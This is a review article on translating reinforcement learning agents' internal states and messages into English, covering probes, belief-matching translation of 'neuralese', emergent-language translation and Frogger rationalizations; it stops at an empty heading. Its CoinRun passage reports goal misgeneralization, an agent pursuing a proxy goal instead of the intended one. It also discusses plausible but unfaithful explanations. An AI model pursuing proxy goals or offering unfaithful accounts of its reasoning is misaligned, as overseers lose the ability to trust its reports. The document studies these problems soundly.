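# Translating the Internal Representations of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents into Natural Language

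## What a reinforcement learning agent holds inside, and what translating it would mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions, and it has produced agents that play chess and Go at a superhuman level. To get from a board position to a move, such an agent computes thousands of numbers that nobody chose or can read directly. The agent's internal representation is what these numbers encode about its situation, its options and the value of those options. Several groups of researchers have tried to put this representation into ordinary sentences. In this field, a translator is any model or procedure that takes the numbers and returns words.

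### How an agent learns and where its numbers arise

Training repeats a cycle. The agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. In chess, the reward can be zero on every move until the last, when it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The policy is the function that maps the agent's observations to its actions.

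Since a good move may pay off only much later, the next reward is a poor guide to action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards still to come, with each one multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures performance in the long run. In many agents, the network outputs an estimate of this value as well as a policy. In a common form of training, an action becomes more probable if it led to a higher return than the estimate and less probable if it led to a lower one. The estimate also moves towards the return the agent obtained.

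Training does all of this by adjusting the network's numbers, called weights. Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The layer's output for a given input is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an activation. Activations change with every observation, even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

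Some agents also need a memory. In Murphy's example of a maze, the agent sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could belong to many places, each of which may call for a different action. A recurrent agent deals with this by carrying an activation, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next and updating it with each action and observation. The hidden state can be large. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's memory cells hold 6,144 numbers for a board of 64 squares.

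### One vector, three sentences

An invented agent whose memory holds only three numbers illustrates the problem a translator faces. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, next to a lamp. If the lamp is green, there is food at the end of the left arm, and if it is red, the food is at the end of the right arm. When the agent reaches the junction, it can no longer see the lamp, and the junction looks the same in both cases. Reaching the food gives a reward of 1, reaching the empty end gives 0, and either ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

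Suppose the hidden state at the junction is (0.7, −0.3, 0.5) after a green lamp and (−0.3, 0.7, 0.5) after a red one. The policy subtracts the second number from the first, multiplies the result by 2.5 and converts it into a probability of going left with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). That gives 92% after green and 8% after red. The value estimate is the first number plus the second plus 0.7 times the third, which is 0.75 in both cases. This estimate is accurate, because the food comes with the third move from the junction, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81 there, and the agent takes the correct turn 92% of the time, giving 0.81 × 0.92 ≈ 0.75.

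Three English sentences fit the vector (0.7, −0.3, 0.5). "The lamp was green" describes the world, "The agent is about to turn left" describes the agent's next move, and "The agent can expect about three quarters of the reward" describes how good its position is. A translation can express any of these or a mixture, and a reader who does not know which can easily mistake a statement about the agent's plans for one about the world.

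In the corridor, the agent's memory of the lamp is hard to distinguish from its planned turn, because both depend on the first number minus the second. If an experimenter overwrote the vector with its red-lamp version, the agent would turn right, but this could be explained equally well by the agent now having a red lamp in memory or by it now being set to turn right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise the same difficulty for language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that an intervention can show that a state bears on a choice without showing whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards one output.

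In trained agents, one kind of content sometimes stays accurate while another degrades. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), plans by predicting how its hidden state would change over moves it has not played. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) turned such hidden states back into pictures of the board in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. The pictures became blurry once the imagined moves ran past the end of the game, but the value estimates stayed accurate for up to ten steps beyond it. A translator given one of those hidden states would have been right about who was winning but would have produced nonsense when describing the board.

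### Looking for one property at a time

A probe is a small, often linear model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from an agent's frozen activations. If the probe predicts that property well on new data, and much better than a similar model trained on raw observations, the activations probably encode the property.

Bush and colleagues used linear probes to look for plans in their Sokoban agent. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a fifth possible answer to each. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network kept for that square. Trained on 3,000 episodes of play, they predicted the agent's later behaviour on held-out levels far better than probes that received the board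 itself. The activations therefore held information about the agent's future moves that a small linear model could not work out from the position. Bush and colleagues also steered the agent by changing these representations, which showed that the representations affect its behaviour. A successful probe alone does not show this, because an activation can contain information that has no effect on what the agent does.

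Some properties are harder to detect with probes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained probes for the next box, the next target, the next action and whether the agent was moving in a cycle. The cycle probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for a probe that always gave the same answer. Such a weak result could mean that the agent does not encode the property, or that it encodes it in a form that a linear model cannot detect. Even a perfect probe returns only one label from a list defined beforehand, so it is poorly suited to finding content that nobody anticipated.

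### Why no dictionary exists

These vectors can't simply be looked up in a dictionary, because nothing in the agents' training ties them to words or even to a fixed code. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's hidden state only to support predictions of policy, value and reward. They did not require it to match the true state of the game or to contain enough information to reconstruct the board, and they placed no other constraint on its meaning. The corridor agent's code is similarly arbitrary. If its first and second numbers were swapped throughout the network, together with the weights that act on them, its behaviour would be unchanged, but a dictionary entry for (0.7, −0.3, 0.5) written before the swap would now be wrong.

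Machine translation between human languages usually learns from parallel data, meaning texts that exist in both languages. The equivalent for an agent would be pairs of an activation and a sentence known to mean the same thing, but no such pairs exist for an agent that has never produced a sentence. A person can write a sentence for each activation, but it will describe what the person sees in the position, which may not be what the agent represents. *Translating Neuralese* (2017), which set out to induce "bilingual dictionaries" between agents' message vectors and human phrases, did not assume that people and agents send equivalent messages in equivalent contexts.

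Translating the numbers one at a time does not help either. In the corridor, the first number contributes to the memory of the lamp, the choice of turn and the value estimate. Šekrst and Geld describe this more generally as the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. Under this hypothesis, a single number has no meaning of its own.

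Human language may also have no word for some of an agent's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Their example is the 37th move in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move surprised strong players, and AlphaGo won the game. If a general concept lay behind the move, nobody has yet understood it. Even where a familiar word seems to fit, Hewitt and colleagues expect the machine's concept to differ from the human one on closer inspection. They recommend new words for machine concepts, partly to guard against researchers' wish to find human ideas in the network.

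Hewitt and colleagues largely grant that a language can describe things for which it has no single word, but they object that the description may be long, cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas. They assume that machine concepts differ from human ones and do not set out to measure the difference. The Sokoban probes, however, found two concepts that any player of the game would recognise. How far an agent's concepts differ from human ones probably depends on the agent and the game. A translator's short, familiar sentence may therefore be the closest one available and still be noticeably inaccurate.

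### Faithful and plausible descriptions

A description is faithful if it matches what the agent represents or computes, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws this distinction for language-processing models and criticizes much of the literature for conflating the two.

The video game CoinRun illustrates the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Anyone watching the trained agent would have said it was going for the coin. But when the coin was placed randomly, the agent generally ignored it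 and ran on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same outcome from a replication. "The agent is heading for the coin" was therefore plausible but unfaithful. "The agent is heading right, and the coin has little to do with it" would have been close to faithful, but hard to believe after watching a hundred successful runs.

Even the second sentence is not exact. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin would have, so the coin had some influence on its behavior. Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated value had learned different stand-ins for the real goal. Faithful sentences about the agent's next move and about what raised its value estimate could therefore have named different things. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes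 in degrees. They argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, and that it should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

People's approval of an explanation does not show that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would not need the explanation. They are especially concerned about text generators that learn from human-written explanations, because training rewards such a generator only for sounding right. A generator trained on what people write about the corridor would mention the memory of a green lamp even for an agent that always turns left. Plausibility also varies with the reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines it as agreement with the user's own understanding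 of the model, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive that user.

A translation can be useful without being true to the agent. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. If people perform better with a translation, that is therefore good evidence that it helps them but weak evidence that it is true to the agent.

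### What people want from a translation

The most immediate use of translation, as CoinRun illustrates, is to find a fault before the agent meets the conditions that expose it. Sentences about an agent's next moves or goals could also help people predict what it will do and help its overseers step in early. People can also learn from an agent that plays better than any person. Hewitt and colleagues recount how researchers taught four top grandmasters new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself.

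Other kinds of explanation serve some of these purposes without translating anything. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, includes methods that treat the agent as a black box and explain it from its observed behaviour. Heat maps mark the pixels or words that most influenced a decision, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe them as claims that some parts of the input are more relevant than others. At the junction in the corridor, a heat map of the current view could not mark the lamp, because the lamp is no longer in view. A bright patch over CoinRun's coin also does not show whether the agent treats the coin as a goal, a landmark or an obstacle.

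Grouping similar states comes closer, since it works on activations. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024), Zhang, Lieffers and colleagues added a module to an agent's network. The module maps the network's activations to points on a plane and sorts them into clusters during training. In the game Ninja, stretches of play in the same cluster had enough in common to be described briefly in words. Fifteen hired evaluators watched clips from Ninja and two other games, and mostly agreed with statements about how interpretable the clusters were. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that agreement measures plausibility. People still have to watch the clips to put the clusters into words.

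## Translating the messages of cooperating agents by matching beliefs

When two agents have to cooperate but cannot see each other, researchers can let each send the other a vector of numbers at every step. The agents develop a meaning for these vectors during training. In *Translating Neuralese*, Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein called this code "neuralese" and translated its messages into English. A message is easier to translate than a whole hidden state because it is meant to give a partner useful information, so a translator can work from what the partner learns from it.

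### The agents, the games and the human players

Each game has two players who share one reward. At every step, a player receives an observation and the other player's last message, then takes an action and sends its own message. Andreas and colleagues used recurrent Q-networks as players. A Q-network estimates the return that would follow each available action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The network takes in the observation, the incoming message and its hidden state of 256 numbers, and outputs the estimates, a new hidden state and a message of 64 numbers. The message feeds directly into the partner's network, so training can trace an error in the partner's estimates back through the message and adjust the weights that produced it.

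In the colour game, both players see two colours, but only the speaker knows which is the target, and the listener has to use the speaker's message to pick it. The bird game works the same way with photographs. In the driving game, two cars move on an 8×8 grid, and each has to reach its own goal without hitting the other, which it cannot see.

The translator also needs examples of how people talk in these situations. For the driving game, the researchers paid pairs of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play in the same fog and exchange messages of one to three words. This gave 382 games and more than 2,000 messages. For colours and birds, they used existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. Each game had a fixed list of possible translations: for colours, every word that appeared at least five times; for birds, the 50 most frequent two-word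 phrases; and for driving, every message sent more than three times.

### Why the likeliest phrase can be a bad translation

An obvious way to translate a vector is to find the situations in which the agent sends it and choose the phrase people use most often in those situations. Andreas and colleagues call this the direct method and use it as a baseline. It therefore returns what a person would say in the agent's place.

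But people often say things that carry little information. The *Translating Neuralese* talk slides give "not sure", "dunno" and "yes" as examples. Suppose a car sends a certain vector only when it is in the intersection, which is one situation in ten. People in the intersection type "ok" 60% of the time and "crossing" 40%. Everywhere else, they also type "ok" 60% of the time but never "crossing". The direct method picks "ok" because people in the intersection type it more often. A listener who reads "ok" still thinks there is a 10% chance that the other car is in the intersection. "Crossing" would have made the listener certain that it was there, as the vector could have done for another agent.

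### Meaning as a belief about the speaker

Andreas and colleagues instead count two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Let s be the speaker's situation and c the listener's own observation, which is the context in which the message arrives. The speaker sends message z in situation s with probability p(z | s), and p(s, c) is the probability that s and c occur together. By Bayes' rule, a listener who receives z should believe

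β(z, c) = p(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s, c) / Σₛ′ p(z | s′) p(s′, c)

where the sum runs over every situation s′ the speaker could be in. For "ok" in the example above, the probability of the intersection is 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.1. For "crossing", it is 0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9) = 1. The formula works equally well when z is a vector and when it is a phrase, which makes the two comparable. It does not require people or agents to carry out this calculation, only that they behave roughly as if they did.

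To compare two beliefs, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(β ‖ β′) = Σₛ β(s) log(β(s) / β′(s))

The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. It is infinite if β′ assigns zero probability to a situation to which β gives positive probability. In the example, "crossing" has a divergence of 0 from the car's vector, while "ok" has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3 with natural logarithms.

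A message can mean different things in different contexts, so the score for a translation is an average over contexts:

q(z, z′) = E[D(β(z, c) ‖ β(z′, c)) | z, z′]

This average weights each pair of s and c in proportion to p(s, c) p(z | s) p(z′ | s), so common situations in which both messages are likely matter most. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest q, and the same procedure in reverse turns a phrase into a vector.

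Summing over every possible situation would take too long, so Andreas and colleagues estimate the score by sampling:

1. Draw a collection of pairs (s, c) from the game.
2. For each pair, keep c and draw some alternative situations s′ that are compatible with it.
3. Find the probability of the vector in s and in each alternative, and scale these numbers to sum to 1. This gives an approximate belief. Do the same for a candidate phrase.
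4. Compute the divergence between the two beliefs, weight it as above and average over all the pairs.
5. Repeat for every phrase on the list and keep the one with the lowest score.

Step 3 requires a model of what people say and a model of what agents send. A small network learned from the human examples to predict a person's phrase from the situation. A similar network learned to imitate the agents' messages from the current observation, without access to their hidden state. If part of a message depends on something the agent saw several steps earlier, this second network cannot reproduce that part, and the translation will probably miss it.

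### Preserving beliefs or preserving actions

*Translating Neuralese* illustrates the choice of criterion with a game about three equally likely shapes. The speaker has one shape in mind, and the listener has to pull a lever for "large" or "small" to match its size. The hexagon and a second shape are large, and the third is small. The speaker's language has a separate name for each shape. The listener's language has only two words, "many" for the hexagon and the small shape, and "few" for the other large shape.

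The word "hexagon" makes a listener who understands it certain of the hexagon. After "many", the probability of the hexagon is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2, so the divergence is 1 × log(1 / (1/2)) = log 2, or about 0.69. After "few", the probability of the hexagon is 0, so the divergence is log(1/0), which is infinite. Belief matching therefore translates "hexagon" as "many". (The average q is strictly undefined for "hexagon" and "few", because no shape calls for both words, but the divergence is enough to reject the pair.)

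A translator designed only to improve the listener's action would choose "few". After "many", the shape is as likely to be small as large, so the listener may pull the wrong lever. After "few", the listener is sure to pull "large", which is correct, but is certain of a shape that the speaker did not mean. A translation can therefore improve decisions without being true, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation marks. Andreas and colleagues call the criterion based on belief "semantic" and the one based on action "pragmatic". They chose the semantic criterion because they wanted people to form true beliefs about how the agents work. The pragmatic criterion would be the natural choice if the only aim were for people and agents to play well together.

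The KL divergence also penalizes overconfident translations much more than vague ones. Under the strict criterion, "many" cannot be translated back into the speaker's language, because each of the three names rules out at least one shape that "many" allows and so has an infinite divergence. A phrase that leaves out some of the message has only a finite divergence. This is useful in a translator because readers notice vagueness more easily than invented detail.

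### What the mathematics guarantees

A translation chosen for its effect on belief might still lead to poor actions. Proposition 1 of *Translating Neuralese* bounds the loss in reward, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the listener picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If the translation's score q is at most D, the expected reward is at most √(2D) lower than for two players who share a language.

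The proof uses the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to the same event. Pinsker's inequality states that δ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and Jensen's inequality extends this to the average over contexts, where δ is at most √(D/2). Replacing one belief with another changes the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most δ. The argument then has three steps:

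1. Take the action that the listener would have chosen after the original message and calculate its expected reward under the translated belief. The result is at most δ lower.
2. Switch to the action that the listener actually chooses after the translation. Under the translated belief, this action is at least as good.
3. Calculate the expected reward of that action under the original belief. This costs at most another δ.

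The total loss is at most 2δ, which averages no more than 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

The bound is useful only for very good translations. With D = 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1, and with D = 0.02 it is at most 0.2. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible rewards, so it no longer limits the loss. The translation of "hexagon" as "many" has D = 0.69, which is past that point. Andreas and colleagues offer the result as intuition about idealized games with one message and one action, not as a guarantee for their driving game.

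Proposition 2 concerns people who use different strategies. Some drivers might report their absolute position on the map, while others report their position relative to something else. Suppose that no phrase belongs to more than one strategy (the disjointness condition). Suppose also that the phrases of one strategy match the agent's messages exactly, with q = 0, and that the phrases of all the others have q above 0. Belief matching then translates every message from the agent into a phrase from the matching strategy, even if very few people use that strategy. The direct method could instead return a phrase from a more popular one. A weaker version of the condition, which requires strategies to be disjoint only within each situation, gives a mixture of human strategies weighted by context.

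The proposition relies on some group of people already using a strategy equivalent to the agent's. If nobody does, the procedure still returns the phrase with the lowest score, however poor the match. Hewitt and colleagues' worry about concepts that people have no words for therefore also applies here. A user could at least recognize a poor match from a high q, but not from the phrase alone.

### How well the translations worked

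In the main test, a listener receives a translated message and two situations, and has to pick the one in which the speaker sent the message, so guessing scores 0.50. For translations into English, the listener was a simulated human, a simple regression model that scores how well a sentence fits a situation and ignores word order. For translations from English, the listener was the trained agent. The last column of the table shows how well the same listener did with messages in its own language.

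| Game | Direction | Random phrase or vector | Direct method | Belief matching | No translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Agent to English | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours | English to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds | Agent to English | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds | English to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving | Agent to English | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
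| Driving | English to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief matching did best in every row. In the bird game, the simulated human scored almost as well with translated agent messages as with human descriptions. In the colour game, it did slightly better with the translations than with human messages. Andreas and colleagues take this to mean that the agent had found a more effective strategy than people had, and that the translation preserved it. Another possible reason is that the translator searched the whole list of phrases for the best match to a belief, which people naming a colour do not do.

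The driving scores were much lower. The direct method did worse than guessing. Belief matching scored 12 to 16 points higher than the direct method but stayed far below the listeners' scores in their own languages. A driver's situation includes its position, orientation, goal and map, and even when two agents shared a code, the listener could identify the situation from a single message only 85% of the time.

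A second test measured how well an agent could drive alongside a person. The researchers replayed a recorded human driver's actions and messages, translating the messages for the agent. The average reward was 1.35 with random translations, 1.49 with the direct method and 1.54 with belief matching, compared with 1.93 for two agents sharing a code. Belief matching closed about a third of the gap between random translation and the pair of agents, and the direct method about a quarter. The agent and recorded driver completed the task 67% of the time with either method, compared with 64% for random translation, 71% for pairs of agents and 77% for pairs of people. The recorded drivers could not react to the agent's messages, so the experiment tested only translation from English, and not whether translating the agent's messages into English would help a person drive.

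### What a translated message leaves out

A fixed list of phrases limits what a translation can reveal. For one pair of birds, the best-scoring phrases included "large bird", "black wings" and "small brown", and Andreas and colleagues concluded that the agent seemed to tell birds apart by coarse attributes such as size and colour. That may be right, but the list consisted of the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in bird descriptions, which are likely to be mostly about such attributes. If the agent had relied on background texture, no phrase on a list like that could have expressed it. The researchers suggested building new sentences out of parts as a next step.

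The evidence about human readers is also indirect, because the scores for translation into English come from a simulated human. Andreas and colleagues report that this model matched the judgments of real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for birds and driving. These figures equal the model's scores on human messages in the table, so they may measure how often it identified a human speaker's situation rather than how often it agreed with people reading the same sentence.

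The method also translates only what the agent sends. The driving agent's hidden state is four times as large as its message and may include plans or value estimates that its partner never needs. Even within the message, belief matching recovers only the speaker's situation as the experimenters defined it. For the corridor agent, it could produce "The lamp was green" if the experimenters had listed the lamp's colour as part of the situation, but not "The agent can expect about three quarters of the reward". Andreas and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to any network with an encoder and a decoder, by treating the encoder as a speaker and the decoder as its listener. In principle, a researcher could then translate activations that the agent never sends.

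### From human instructions to an agent's own regions

Large language models offer another way to connect human phrases with an agent's internal code, without a fixed list. Ma, Nguyen and Xu (2025) tested four of them on translating English into the agent's terms in *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?* Their agent learned with the STAR algorithm, which divides the space of possible goals into regions. STAR groups states from which the agent can reach similar places, and splits the regions further as the agent gains experience. The agent's high level chooses a region to head for, its middle level turns this into a concrete subgoal, and its low level moves the body.

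The agent controlled a simulated four-legged robot in two environments. In Ant Maze, it had to follow a corridor with two bends, and in Ant Fall, it had to push a block into a pit and walk across it. Ma and colleagues took four divisions of each space into regions, each from a different stage of training. The number of regions grew from a handful at the start to more than 20 at the end. Each language model received a map with numbered regions, a list of which regions touch, the start and the goal, and an instruction such as to move right past the wall, then up, then left. The model then had to return the sequence of regions along that route. The score, G-BLEU, measures how much this sequence overlaps with one written by an expert, where 1 is a perfect match.

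All four models scored 1 on the coarsest division of both environments. On the finest division of Ant Maze, GPT o3-mini scored 0.87, Grok 0.89, DeepSeek-r1 0.65 and Claude 3.7 0.34. In Ant Fall, the scores fell at the second division and partly recovered later. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the shapes of the regions. In the second division, one large region lay next to several small ones, so "go right" could lead to any of them. Splitting the large region later removed the ambiguity. In further tests, GPT o3-mini scored low on the part of the route after the block, where the robot's action changes the map.

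Eleven people then wrote separate instructions for each division while looking at its layout. If the language model had used the regions as intended, each set of instructions should have worked best on its own division, but mismatched instructions sometimes worked better. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model relied on surface patterns and that such language is not a reliable way to infer or verify an agent's decisions.

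Their experiment is only indirect evidence about that use, because they never asked a model to describe the agent in words. They also gave the models numbered regions on a map, which a person can read too, rather than the agent's activations. The four models are well behind those of 2026, so the scores may be out of date. The dependence on how finely the agent divides its space is more likely to hold for newer models, since an instruction like "go right" contains too little information to choose between ten small regions.

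### Translating emergent languages without paired examples

Belief matching requires knowing how likely each message is in each situation. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate without this knowledge. They call their work the first translation of an emergent language (a code that agents develop in training) without parallel data, and they count *Translating Neuralese* among the studies that used such data. Andreas and colleagues say their method in *Translating Neuralese* used none. The disagreement is largely about what counts as parallel data, since nobody paired the agents' messages with people's messages, but both sets of messages came with the situations they referred to.

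In the games of Levy and colleagues, a sender is shown a photograph and sends six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and a receiver must use them to pick out the photograph from a set of ten. The agents learned by contrasting right and wrong images, not from rewards over a series of actions, so they are only loosely related to the agents in the driving game. The translator's training data contains no messages paired with sentences. It starts as a language model trained on English, then trains on a set of messages and a separate set of image captions. It learns to repair damaged text, and it also trains by back-translation, in which it translates a message into English and learns to recover the original from the result, and does the same starting from English. Natural language autoencoders similarly use reconstruction to avoid needing parallel data for activations.

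The translations were fluent and often named the main object in the photograph. They scored between 6.08 and 9.21 on BLEU, depending on the game. BLEU measures the overlap of words and phrases with reference captions on a scale up to 100. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the translator was using information in the trained agents' messages and not just producing typical captions. The same method scored 5.65 on translating Chinese captions into English. A separate model was used to score how well the sentences matched the photographs, giving 0.19 for translations from the best game, 0.15 for untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions. Some translations added objects that were not there, such as a mouse, which Levy and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of caption lengths in training.

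The BLEU score measures how closely a translation matches a caption, which is what a person would say about the photograph. This makes the result for one game hard to interpret. All ten photographs in that game show the same kind of thing, such as giraffes, and the receiver still found the right one 70.5% of the time. A message that meant only "giraffe" could not have helped it choose. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on features such as the camera angle, the background or the size of the object. Yet translations from this game had the second-highest BLEU score of the four. A translation can therefore score well by describing the picture as a person would, while missing the detail that made the message useful. For future work, Levy and colleagues propose a better test, in which the message is translated into English and back before the receiver uses it to play the game.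 If the receiver still found the right photograph, the English translation must have kept the information it needed.

Translation is still difficult with labelled examples. UniReps' *Neural Babel* describes a small project in which a speaker network sees five objects, some of them selected by a rule such as "red and circle". It then sends 12 numbers to a listener, which identified the selected objects with 99.56% accuracy. A translator trained on more than a million messages labelled with their rules produced the exact rule only 38% of the time, or 43% if any rule that selects the same objects counts as correct. The translator caused much of the error, since only 61% of its outputs were meaningful rules. But messages for the same rule also differed considerably, which suggests that they carried other information. The labels gave the rule used to make the selection, and the speaker may have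 described the selection in another way.

Another option is to give agents human language from the beginning. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents both to act and to describe their observations in a human-defined language. They report that these agents outperformed agents that had developed their own codes. Such messages need no translation, but the training teaches agents to describe what they see as people would, and an agent can do this correctly while basing its actions on something it was never trained to mention.

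## Explaining an agent from its states and actions alone

Belief matching needs the vectors that one agent sends to another, but other methods need nothing from the agent except a record of the states it encountered and the actions it took. From this record, they produce sentences about why the agent took those actions. They work on any agent, whether it runs on a neural network, a table of numbers or hand-written rules. They are the natural baseline for translating activations, because there is little reason to read the activations if a sentence based on behaviour is just as informative.

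### Frogger and the remarks of human players

In the arcade game Frogger, a frog must cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, asked 12 people to play it while thinking aloud. The players matched each remark to the move it explained, giving 225 pairs. These pairs resemble the parallel data that agents lack, but the remarks explain human players' moves, not an agent's.

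Many different explanations of a move can be correct, so the researchers needed a way to mark a generated sentence as right or wrong. They used the players' remarks to write a grammar, a set of rules for choosing a suitable remark based on the position before a move, the move and the position after it. They then generated remarks for every possible combination and trained an encoder-decoder on most of them. The encoder, a recurrent network, turns the symbols for the two positions and the move into a vector, which a second recurrent network, the decoder, turns into a sentence one word at a time.

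Ehsan and colleagues scored each new sentence by finding the most similar sentence in the grammar and checking whether that sentence came from the correct rule. The encoder-decoder was right 77.7% of the time on a map with 25% obstacles, 68.7% with 50% and 80.0% with 75%. Always choosing the most common rule gave between 16.8% and 20.4%, and choosing a sentence at random gave 0%. These scores show that the network learned when a remark suits a situation. Because the correct answers came from a grammar based on people's remarks, the scores give no evidence about why the agent moved.

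The paper describes its method as translating the agent's internal representations of states and actions, but the input is the game map and the chosen move, not the agent's activations. The input also includes the position after the move, which did not exist when the agent made its choice.

Ehsan and colleagues call such a sentence a rationalization, meaning an explanation of the agent's behaviour as if a person had behaved that way. They state that it need not reflect the agent's real decision process. They argue that people do not always have conscious access to the reasons for their own actions and may invent a plausible explanation when pressed, yet listeners still accept it as some insight into the speaker's mind. Rationalizations are also quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand, and they may make people more willing to work with a machine. The researchers recommend adding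 other methods for users who need a more accurate explanation.

Differences between agents and people weaken the comparison. Listeners can learn something from a person's invented reasons partly because their minds are similar to that person's and they would often act for similar reasons. Ehsan and colleagues themselves point out that reinforcement learning does not learn to play Frogger the way people do, so a human player's reason for a move is an uncertain guide to the agent's.

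### What human raters preferred

The first test with human raters used a made-up emergency in which people had to stay inside a dome and rely on robots to fetch food. Fifty-three adults watched three robots that behaved identically but expressed themselves differently. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values for its options. The rationalizing robot received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and the numerical robot received the most last-place rankings. One participant said that the rationalizing robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot". Since the robots behaved identically, these rankings measure how much people liked the sentences, not how much they learned from them.

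*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later account of the project, describes this stage as an existence proof that treating explanation as translation could work satisfactorily. The next stage used explanations spoken by people instead of sentences generated from a grammar. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every move while the player explained it into a microphone. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves. The researchers now called the sentences "rationales", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses.

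One generator was trained with only a 7×7 window around the frog as input, and another with the whole board. The two sometimes gave different reasons for the same move, so the difference came from the generators. In one example, when the frog moved right, the first generator's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The second's was that the frog would be more central and have more time to react to cars from either side.

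In a study with 128 people, both generators' rationales received better ratings than remarks picked at random from the players' data, but worse ratings than the best human remarks. Participants rated how far each rationale gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the action and helped them understand it. Another 65 people compared the two generators directly:

| Question | Preferred the 7×7 window | Preferred the whole board |
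|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

The agent in this project used tabular Q-learning, which stores the estimated return of each action in a table instead of a neural network. It learned to play well with only a limited window, and the first generator's window matched it. Most people therefore preferred the generator that could mention things the agent could not see. One participant wanted the fuller rationales after a mistake because they would reveal the steps behind it and so help fix the robot's reasoning, but the generator had no access to those steps. The moves in these two studies also came from human players, so the ratings are not evidence of how well people understood an agent.

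*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) criticizes the Frogger work for focusing on perceived understanding. It generates explanations from the state, the action, a utility function (a score for how good an outcome is) and domain knowledge, and measures how well people then perform the task themselves. An explanation that merely sounds good is less likely to pass this test, but one that passes may still not be faithful to the agent.

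### Ms. Pacman and labels from saliency maps

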